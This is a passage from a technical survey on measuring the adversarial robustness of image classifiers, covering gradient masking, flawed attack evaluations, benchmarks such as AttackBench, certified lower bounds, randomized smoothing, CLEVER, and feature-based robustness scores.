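In the example the gradient was correct, but under gradient masking it can be zero, random or numerically useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The paper's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

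Three of the broken defences show the main ways to spoil a gradient. Every accuracy below is for ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.031.

| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Brightness becomes a row of on/off values | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Each prediction uses a different random change | 32.8% | 0% |
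| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A second network repeatedly alters the image first | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a brightness of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually alters none of these digits, so the gradient is zero. The new attack runs the classifier exactly as built to get the prediction, but computes the gradient as if each on/off step were a smooth ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the search. The same method also defeated PixelDefend.

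The attack on the random resizing defence averages the gradient over many random resizings, which gives a direction that works for most of them. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack over many resizings as computationally impossible.

Both defences whose claims survived used adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031.

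Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats one that uses gradients, although the second has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, because it could turn the image into one of another class.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
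- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

They warned that these five signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still used the signs as a sufficient test. Their paper studied defences that inject random noise into the network. Some forms of gradient masking don't show the five signs, so a defence that passes the checklist may still be masking its gradients.

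Guidelines for evaluating defences came out in 2019, but *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) recounts that later work found overstated robustness in 13 newer defences. Automation has probably helped more than the guidelines. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted models and flags a model when AutoAttack's one black-box attack does better than its gradient-based ones, which is the second sign on the list.

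### Too few steps, the wrong loss or the wrong model

Even with usable gradients, a search can overstate robustness if its settings are poorly chosen. Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defences, using 100 test images for each. One was an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, which its developers had tested with ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that test, 48% of the images survived, but none survived when they used 100 steps.

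The choice of loss can also make a search overstate robustness. Many attacks raise the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities that the network computes from its logits. Suppose the top logit leads by 2 in a two-class network. The other class then has a probability of about 12%, and the loss has a clear gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction the same, but the lead becomes 200 and the other class's probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, so the computed gradient vanishes.

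A search can overstate robustness if its loss is poorly suited to the model. When Pintor and colleagues tested defensive distillation, an early defence, APGD with cross-entropy left the model with 99% robust accuracy, while APGD with a loss built from ratios of logit differences reduced it to 0%. But a loss that works on one model can fail on another. Against a defence that tries to detect attacked images, cross-entropy brought robust accuracy down to 3%, while the logit-ratio loss left it at 68%. The obvious precaution is to try both losses and keep the more successful attack on each image.

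An attack can also overstate robustness by targeting a different model from the one being tested. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and compression has no useful gradient. Its inventors therefore attacked the network without the compression step and passed the resulting images through the full defence. In a repeat of this test, 74% of images survived. About 1% survived an attack that approximated the gradient of the compression step and pushed images well past the decision boundary.

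### Faulty code

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last point of the search instead of the best one. They repeated the published evaluation of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. On 23% of the images, the attack changed the prediction during the search but not at its last point, so the evaluation counted those images as robust.

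A poor default setting in the search does more harm than a bug that crashes the program, because people notice a crash, while the poor setting only makes the robustness estimate too large.

### What AttackBench measured

The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues shows how much such details matter. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six public libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran each with its default settings and a limit of 2,000 queries per image. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Seven of the nine had some defence, including one with k-winners-take-all, which they chose because it masks gradients. They ran all 102 implementations on the full CIFAR-10 test set, then ran the 35 that had done well enough there on 5,000 ImageNet images.

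To score an attack, they start from its robustness curve, which plots the share of images still classified correctly at each budget. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. They then build a pooled curve by taking, for every image, the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. The optimality score compares the two:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A\* is the area under the pooled curve. An attack that finds no adversarial perturbations scores 0%, and one that matches the pool on every image scores 100%.

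Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the pool's distances for them are 1 and 2. Then ε₀ and ρε₀ are both 2. The pooled curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 1 and at 50% up to 2, so the area under it, A\*, is 1.5. An attack that finds distances of 1.2 and 2.4 has an area of 1.6 up to ε₀, so its score is (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.5) = 80%.

The score compares an attack with the other attacks and not with the true distance, so if all of them miss the same nearby perturbation, the best one still scores 100%. The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. Adding a third image to the example, with a distance of 20 that every attack finds, raises the score from 80% to 98%, although the attack is as far off as before on the first two images. Cinà and colleagues intended milder penalties on robust models, but as a result an attack can score near 100% despite large relative errors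 on typical images.

On CIFAR-10 the best average scores were 98.4% for σ-zero under ℓ0, 93.2% for PDPGD under ℓ1, 92.9% for DDN under ℓ2, and 97.6% under ℓ∞ for a version of APGD that targets several classes in turn. No attack reached 100%, so the pooled estimate was tighter than any single attack's. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended pooling attacks image by image. If one attack breaks half the images and a second breaks the other half, each gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but pooling them gives 0%.

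### The same attack in two libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. For APGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the inventors' code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. Roughly, 0% means finding nothing and 100% means matching the pool. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary by members of the same group, credits the 90.9% to another library, AdvLib, but the original benchmark's scores for individual models fit the inventors' code better.

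Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting. ART restarts the attack from five random points, while the inventors' code uses one. Restarts usually make an attack stronger, as in the one-feature example. But in the benchmark, the restarts and the search over budgets shared the same 2,000 queries, and the search ran out before it had tried the smaller budgets.

On ImageNet, the inventors' implementation of APGD was weaker than AdvLib's. It scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's scored 95.9% and 97%. AdvLib uses the logit-ratio loss by default, and the inventors' version ran with cross-entropy.

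Some entries in the benchmark don't make sense. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it can't have searched for a perturbation. The benchmark lists its score as 66% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although the formula should give about 0. The scores at the bottom of the rankings are therefore somewhat suspect. The gaps between working versions of APGD are more credible because they have known causes.

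The query limit helps compare attacks fairly, but it is a poor rule for measuring a classifier's robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Someone who wants a tight estimate should let the search run until more queries stop helping, and ART's five restarts would then probably not worsen the estimate.

### Checking whether an attack has failed

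Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure.

| Check | When it fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Substitute a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over many random draws |
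| Silent success | An earlier point changed the prediction and the returned one doesn't | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The perturbed image fools the stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

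The first two checks run on ten images before the attack starts, since there's no point in attacking thousands of images with a useless gradient. The tester then runs the attack and looks at the next three checks. If any of them reveals a problem, the tester fixes it and runs the attack again. The last check is for attacks that still fail when nothing else looks wrong.

In the original evaluations of the seven re-examined defences, between 32% and 95% of images withstood attack. After the repairs, between 0% and 9% did. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran the checks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one whose evaluations they considered sound, and no check detected a problem. The checks also detected no problem with a linear malware detector for Android, which makes sense because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

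The repairs for the last two checks are the hardest because the procedure doesn't automate them. Someone who understands the defence has to change the loss or adapt the attack to it. For k-winners-take-all, some checks still fired after every repair, so the final 9% may be too high.

The checks also fired on six newer defences, most from RobustBench. With no limit on the perturbation, APGD failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per model. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. That is a fair warning about the attack, but they didn't produce a lower robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, so they haven't shown that the existing figures are wrong. They also note that a stronger attack might succeed even if no check fires, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

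In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the path of an attack reveals anything further. He recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. He compared three versions of the network, one with ordinary training and two adversarially trained at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, he followed 3,000 images that it classified correctly.

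| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Average loss after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.388 or 0.440 |
| Trained at 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.440 or 0.388 |

Durgule reports two similar losses without stating which network each belongs to. He contrasts them with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and concludes that loss curves can't rank models. The contrast is weaker than it looks because he recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves.

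His result on gradients is more useful. At the start of the attack, successive gradients pointed in similar directions for the network trained at 0.1 (average cosine 0.76) but much less so for the network trained at 0.2 (0.20). The more robust network had less steady gradients, so steadiness is a poor guide to robustness. The number of steps before the prediction changed separated the three networks most clearly, but that number depends on the step size and isn't a distance. The study covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

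### When the errors differ between classifiers

If an attack overstated every distance by the same factor, it would still rank classifiers correctly. Suppose the true distance on some input is 1 for classifier A and 1.2 for classifier B. Overstating both by 30% gives 1.3 and 1.56, so B still ranks as more robust. But if the attack works badly on A and well on B, the estimates might be 2 and 1.3, which would wrongly rank A as more robust.

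The order reverses when the overstatement factor for A, divided by the factor for B, exceeds the ratio of B's true distance to A's. Here the factors are 2 and about 1.08, so their ratio is about 1.85, which exceeds 1.2. When the true distances are closer, a smaller difference between the factors can reverse the order. If the true distances are 1 for A and 1.02 for B, the order reverses when A's factor is 3% larger than B's. Testing more images doesn't help, because the estimated distances are never too small, so their errors can't cancel in an average.

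Thermometer encoding is a real example of overstated robustness. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced the 80% to 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The original evaluation had already shown a warning sign, because images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the gradient attack did.

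AttackBench shows the same unevenness within a single attack. AdvLib's version of FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% under ℓ∞ on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.6% on k-winners-take-all. It changed the prediction on almost every image there, but with perturbations so large that they were nearly useless as estimates of the smallest one. A researcher who checked FAB on the other four would have good reason to trust it, and would then rank k-winners-take-all as far more robust than it is.

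Two estimated distances therefore can't show which classifier is more robust. In the example, the estimates prove only that A's distance is at most 2 and B's is at most 1.3, so either distance could be larger. Proving that B is more robust requires a certified lower bound for B that is larger than the estimate for A. A certified lower bound is a size below which no perturbation changes the prediction. If a better attack lowered A's estimate to 1.05, a certified bound of 1.1 for B would be enough.

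## Lower bounds and scores computed without an attack

An attack gives an upper bound on the true distance. A lower bound requires an argument that no perturbation below some size changes the prediction. If an attack flips a prediction with a perturbation of size 0.5 and a proof rules out everything below 0.3, the true distance lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Better attacks and better proofs narrow this range.

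The main kinds of proof are easiest to compare on a network small enough to solve by hand. This one has a single feature, x, and two ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network's score is

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) − 0.5

The score is 0.5 for x above −1, falls steadily as x decreases from −1 to −2, crossing zero at −1.5, and stays at −0.5 below −2. The true distance from the input 0 to the decision boundary is therefore 1.5, but DeepFool can't find it because the gradient at 0 is zero.

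### Dividing the margin by its fastest rate of change

In the linear example, the score was 12 and could fall by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 size, so the distance was 2.4. For other classifiers, dividing the logit margin by the fastest rate at which it can shrink gives a lower bound on the distance. That rate is the margin's Lipschitz constant, which equals the largest dual norm that its gradient reaches, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

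A constant that holds only near the input gives a better bound than one that holds everywhere. Let m be the margin over one rival class, and L the fastest rate at which that margin can change within a distance R of the input. A perturbation δ no larger than R lowers the margin by at most L‖δ‖, so the margin stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/L. Taking every rival class into account,

d(x; f) ≥ min(m₁/L₁, m₂/L₂, …, R)

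The bound is capped at R because the rates hold only inside the region. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this bound and extends it to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so R can be arbitrarily large and the bound equals the true distance.

In the small network the steepest slope is 1, so the bound over the whole line is 0.5/1 = 0.5. With R = 1 the bound improves to 1, because the score is flat within that distance of the input and only the cap R limits the bound. With any larger R, the region includes part of the slope and the bound falls back to 0.5. Neither value reaches 1.5, because the formula assumes that the margin shrinks at its fastest rate all the way.

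Finding L is the hard part. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change gives an upper bound on L. Each of the small network's two layers can stretch a change by √2, so the product is 2 and the lower bound drops to 0.25. Weng and colleagues note that such products often give very loose bounds for deep networks. The logit margin alone gives no information about L, but it can still help to flag fragile inputs, as a later section explains.

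*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives a different lower bound for smooth networks, using the gradient at the input and a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. If the margin is m, the gradient's size is b and its rate of change is at most a, the bound is (−b + √(b² + 2am))/a, again capped at R.

The circle from the search section shows how it behaves. At the input (2, 0) the score is 3, the gradient has length 4, and the gradient changes by 2 per unit of distance. The bound is 0.65, and it tightens for inputs closer to the boundary:

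| Input | True distance | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.65 |
| (1.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| (1.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Over a short distance, almost any smooth classifier is nearly linear, and for linear classifiers the distance formula is exact. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues used this in 2022 to develop two fast estimates of the ℓ2 distance, with a bound on the error for inputs close enough to the boundary. The error bound also gives a lower bound on the distance. If an estimate of 0.1 can be at most 20% too high, the true distance is at least 0.083. How close the input must be depends on how sharply the network's boundary bends, which is hard to compute for a deep network.

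### Checking every case

Exact verification removes the slack by treating each combination of switched-on and switched-off neurons separately. Once we fix which neurons are on, a ReLU network is linear, and finding the smallest perturbation is a routine optimisation problem. The small network has three possible combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Region | Score | Distance to nearest flip |
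|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x > −1 | 0.5 | none |
| on | off | −2 < x ≤ −1 | x + 1.5 | 1.5 |
| off | off | x ≤ −2 | −0.5 | 2 |

The smallest entry, 1.5, is the true distance. Two neurons have at most four combinations, but 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰. Solvers discard groups of combinations, as in the method for tree ensembles, but they can't always discard enough.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given region that produces a given kind of output. The easy half of the proof is showing that a computer can quickly check a claim that such an input exists, if the claim states which neurons are on.

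The other half shows that the question can encode any 3-SAT problem. Such a problem has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables (or their opposites) to be true. With true as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if any of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore count how many conditions an input meets, with extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1. Solving the problem means determining whether any input meets all the conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

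Verifying a single input on a network of a few hundred neurons could take hours in 2018, according to the paper on CLEVER's extensions. But Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used an integer-programming solver to check one small MNIST classifier on every test digit at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the digits and proved that the rest had none within that budget.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

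Bound propagation is faster because it doesn't split into cases. It starts with the range of values that each feature can take within the budget, computes a range for each neuron's output, and continues layer by layer to the score. If the score's range excludes zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

For the small network at budget ε, the first neuron lies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, and the second between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The lowest score consistent with those ranges is (2 − ε) − (1 + ε) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 2ε, so the method certifies the input up to 0.25. It is too cautious because it combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest. Both neurons depend on the same x, so they can't take those values together.

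Better versions track the dependence by carrying linear formulas in x instead of ranges. Up to ε = 1 both neurons stay on, the x terms cancel, and the score is exactly 0.5. Beyond that, the second neuron's output bends inside the range, and the method replaces it with a straight line above it. In this example the replacement loses no precision, and the certified lower bound is 1.5. In a deep network each replacement usually loses a little precision, and the losses accumulate.

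In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) report that AI², an early tool that passes sets of possible values through a network, handled more than 1,200 neurons in minutes, while the solver by Katz and colleagues took hours. However, an input that AI² fails to certify may still be robust.

### Adding noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified much larger networks by changing the classifier. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the original classifier f gives most often. Call the resulting classifier g. If f returns the top class for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

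r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the prediction of g. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, about 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.25, these shares give radii of 0.32 and 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the other class fills everything beyond a flat boundary. If p is 90%, that boundary lies 1.28σ from the input. Moving the input that far puts it on the boundary, where its noisy copies fall on each side equally often and g's prediction is about to change. For any other arrangement of the classes with the same p, the input can move at least as far before the top class loses its lead.

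We can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, we can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.8σ. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that was certifiably correct on 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, changes each by a third of one brightness step.

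The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. f might change its prediction at a distance of 0.001, in a region so small that the noise almost never lands there, and p would hardly change. The radius therefore can't be used as a lower bound alongside an upper bound found by attacking f, though it can be used with one found by attacking g. Researchers average the radius over test sets to compare smoothed classifiers.

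### CLEVER

CLEVER keeps the original classifier and works on large networks, but it gives up the proof. Weng and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as an estimate of the Lipschitz lower bound. The name stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one input and one rival class, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance R of the input, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and record the largest dual norm.
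2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This curve has a finite upper end, and the fitted end point is the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by the estimate. If the result exceeds R, return R.

Repeating this for every rival class and keeping the lowest result gives the overall score.

The curve is needed because random points will rarely hit the exact spot where the gradient is largest. A theorem about extreme values says that the maximum of many independent random draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end, so it suits a gradient that is bounded. That end point can lie above every gradient in the sample.

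For nearly all images, a standard test by Weng and colleagues didn't reject the fit. This supports the curve where there are data, but the estimated end point could still be too low if no sample landed in a small, steep region. The theory also applies less well to ReLU networks, because their gradients take only finitely many values. With enough samples, every batch would include the largest value, and the maxima would no longer follow a Weibull curve.

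The full calculation uses 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. At the reported time per batch, this takes from 24 minutes for MobileNet to 74 minutes for Inception-v3, both ImageNet networks, on one 2017-era graphics card. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

They compared the scores with the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack found. These are some of their average ℓ2 results:

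| Network | Rival class | Attack's distance | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| 7-layer network, CIFAR-10 | any | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Bounded-ReLU network, MNIST | random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| One-hidden-layer network, CIFAR-10 | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

In the last two rows the supposed lower bound is larger than perturbations that changed the prediction, so the scores must be wrong for at least some images. The score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the rival class, and for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Most scores do fall below the attack's distance, as Weng and colleagues emphasise, but a lower bound must do so for every image.

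They also suggest that a wide gap between the score and an attack may mean that a stronger attack exists, but it may equally mean that the bound is loose. In the small network, for example, the exact Lipschitz bound over the whole line is 0.5, but no perturbation smaller than 1.5 changes the prediction.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER relies on gradients at sampled points, so gradient masking can distort its score just as it distorts the result of an attack.

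His example is a staircase function. It starts with a score of 1 − x and the input 0, whose true distance is 1. The function rounds x to a fine grid before computing the score, but replaces each vertical jump with a very steep ramp so that it still has a Lipschitz constant. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, the boundary hardly moves, but the steepest slope is a billion. The proper Lipschitz bound is then a billionth, which is correct but too small to be useful. CLEVER instead overestimates the distance. With probability 99.95%, all 512,000 sampled points land on flat parts, where the gradient is zero. The estimated rate is then zero and the score equals the cap, which is 5 with the R = 5 that Weng and colleagues used.

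Goodfellow added that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can accidentally reduce gradients to zero in the same way. The user then gets a high score without any warning.

In their reply, a paper on extensions of CLEVER, Weng and colleagues argued that the method is meant for people who can see inside the model. It uses the logits, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and the many random points it samples are likely to fall outside small flat regions. To handle a rounding step, they adopted the substitute gradient that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding.

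A test of this method used 100 images and DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network. With the runner-up as the rival class, the average ℓ2 score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when the images were first reduced to 3 bits per colour channel, and 0.115 when they were first compressed with JPEG. Neither step raised the score, so this kind of masking no longer inflated it.

The reply deals with masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that such a user could remove the staircase and get a reasonable estimate, and his point that the score can fail silently still stands. The repaired score also no longer bounds the distance for the defended model. Reducing a pixel to 3 bits leaves a brightness of 32 unchanged but turns 31 into 0, so changing the image by one step can change the network's input by 32. A perturbation far smaller than the score could therefore flip the prediction.

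The same paper tested a version of CLEVER based on the second bound, which uses the gradient's rate of change. On a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, it gave a higher score than the original for 82% of images when the rival was the runner-up, but for only 24% when the rival was a random class. That fits the circle example, where the bound was tightest near the boundary. The original scores were four to five and a half times smaller than the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, so even when CLEVER works as intended, the two methods leave a wide range for the size of the smallest perturbation.

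### Estimating the distance from both sides

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran attacks and CLEVER on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images. They compared three networks of similar design, one with ordinary training, one that also saw random noise and other random alterations during training, and one with adversarial training. For each image they kept the smaller of the distances from two attacks. They set CLEVER's R to the largest distance the attacks found on any image, and used the same number of samples as Weng and colleagues.

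| Network | Norm | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Scores above the attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Noise-trained | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Noise-trained | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ2 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 14% |

The last column undercounts invalid scores because it includes only those that an attack has refuted. A score between the true distance and the attack's distance is also invalid, but the comparison does not detect it.

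CLEVER did worst on the noise-trained network. Siedel and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that training with random noise makes a network steady in random directions but not in the worst one, while CLEVER measures slopes at random points to find steep ones. Taking more samples reduced the share of the ordinary network's ℓ2 scores that were above the attack's distance, from 37% with 5 batches of 5 points to 15% with the full setting. The full setting took 18.6 hours for 500 images on the ordinary network and 32.5 hours on the noise-trained one.

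Under ℓ1, the error for the ordinary network was in the opposite direction. The average score was 0.18 against an attack distance of 3.66, and many images scored zero. The range between these averages is too wide to rank classifiers of similar robustness. Siedel and colleagues conclude that a reliable lower bound needs verification methods with guarantees, but they found the attack half of the procedure useful.

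### ROBY and the Robustness Difference Index

Two further scores use the feature vectors from one of a network's last layers and need neither an attack nor a Lipschitz bound. If the vectors within each class are close together and the classes are far apart, the inputs should be far from the decision boundary.

ROBY, by Chen and colleagues, looks at each pair of classes. It adds the average distance of each class's vectors from that class's centre, subtracts the distance between the two centres, and averages the result over all pairs. A lower value is supposed to mean a more robust network. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose the Robustness Difference Index instead:

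RDI = (between − within) / max(between, within)

"Within" is the average distance of the vectors from their class centre, averaged over classes, and "between" is the average distance of the class centres from their common centre. The value runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose one class has feature vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) and another has (0, 3) and (0, 5). The class centres are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the common centre is (1, 2), "within" is 1 and "between" is about 2.24, so RDI is 0.55. ROBY, before any rescaling, is 1 + 1 − 4.47 = −2.47. If the network multiplied all its features by 10, its predictions could stay the same and RDI would still be 0.55, but unrescaled ROBY would become −24.7. ROBY rescales its distances to deal with this, but it does so separately for each network, and Song and colleagues object that the results are not comparable between networks.

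Neither score measures anything in the input space, where the perturbation happens. Suppose two networks each compute one feature from an input x and predict by its sign, and the test inputs are −1 and 1. The first network returns x. The second returns −1 up to x = 0.98, then its output rises through zero at 0.99 and stays at 1 from x = 1. Both give the features −1 and 1 on the test inputs, so both get a perfect RDI of 1. But the distance from the input 1 to the decision boundary is 1 for the first network and 0.01 for the second.

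The case for these scores therefore rests on their empirical agreement with attacks. Chen and colleagues compared ROBY with the success rate of PGD on ten ordinarily trained networks for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. Song and colleagues tested six or seven networks on each of five image datasets. On every dataset, RDI ranked the networks in the same order as the average success rate of four attacks. RDI took 4.4 seconds per network on average, while PGD took 133.

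ROBY did much worse in their tests. The correlation between ROBY and attack success, calculated from their figures for six CIFAR-10 networks, is about −0.04, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 0.89 and 0.98. The two groups trained their own networks and chose their own attack settings, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a score that loses its agreement with attack success when another group tests it isn't dependable.

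Agreement with an attack is also weak evidence for a score if the attack itself is weak. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues gave PGD an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 but only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move each pixel by at most 0.025 from where it started. Their ordinarily trained networks kept between 9% and 27% accuracy, whereas Siedel and colleagues' ordinary network kept 0% at a budget of 8/255, less than a third as large. The black-box attack in Song and colleagues' comparison also beat PGD on all six networks, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. A stronger attack might well have reduced all six networks to zero accuracy, and there would then have been no ranking to compare with RDI's.

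If an attack fails on a network because of gradient masking, a score that agrees with the attack wrongly appears accurate, and a score that correctly rates the network as fragile appears wrong. This affects CLEVER's validation less, because any successful perturbation smaller than its lower bound shows that the bound is wrong. ROBY and RDI do not specify a distance, so no single perturbation can refute them.

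Comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones is a better test, since adversarial training is the defence that has held up best under strong attacks. Chen and colleagues report that adversarial training improved ROBY on the original test images in nearly every case. But on CIFAR-10 most of the changes are small, such as from 0.2088 to 0.2061 for ResNet101 and from 0.4138 to 0.4133 for ResNet50. The ordinary ResNet101 scores better than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks, so choosing by ROBY would favour a less robust network over those nine unless adversarial training did almost nothing for them.

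## From instances to one number for a classifier

A test set of 10,000 images gives 10,000 distances for each classifier. To compare two classifiers, people usually reduce each list to a single number, a classifier index. Several indices are in use, and they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders even when every distance is exact.

In a made-up example, four classifiers each get the same five inputs right, and the search covers perturbations up to a maximum size of 5.

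| Classifier | Distances on the five inputs |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 4.6 |
| B | 0.6 on all five |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, and three inputs that no perturbation up to the cap flips |
| D | 0.3 on all five |

Five ways of summarising these distances give the following values:

| Summary | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, counting unflipped inputs as 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.08 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.6 | above 5 | 0.3 |
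| Mean over flipped inputs only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share of inputs flipped within 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean over inputs flipped within 0.5 | 0.1 | none flipped | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Classifier A is more robust than B by the mean, but B is six times as robust as A by the median. Averaging only over inputs whose predictions the search changed ranks D above C, even though the search failed to change the prediction on three of C's inputs.

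### The mean distance and its baseline

Fawzi and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the mean changed-answer distance under ℓ2:

ρ(f) = E[d(x; f)]

E stands for the average over the distribution of inputs, in practice over a test set. The mean depends only on the total distance, so adding 4.5 to one input's distance raises the mean as much as adding 0.9 to each of five. In A, a single input accounts for 92% of the total.

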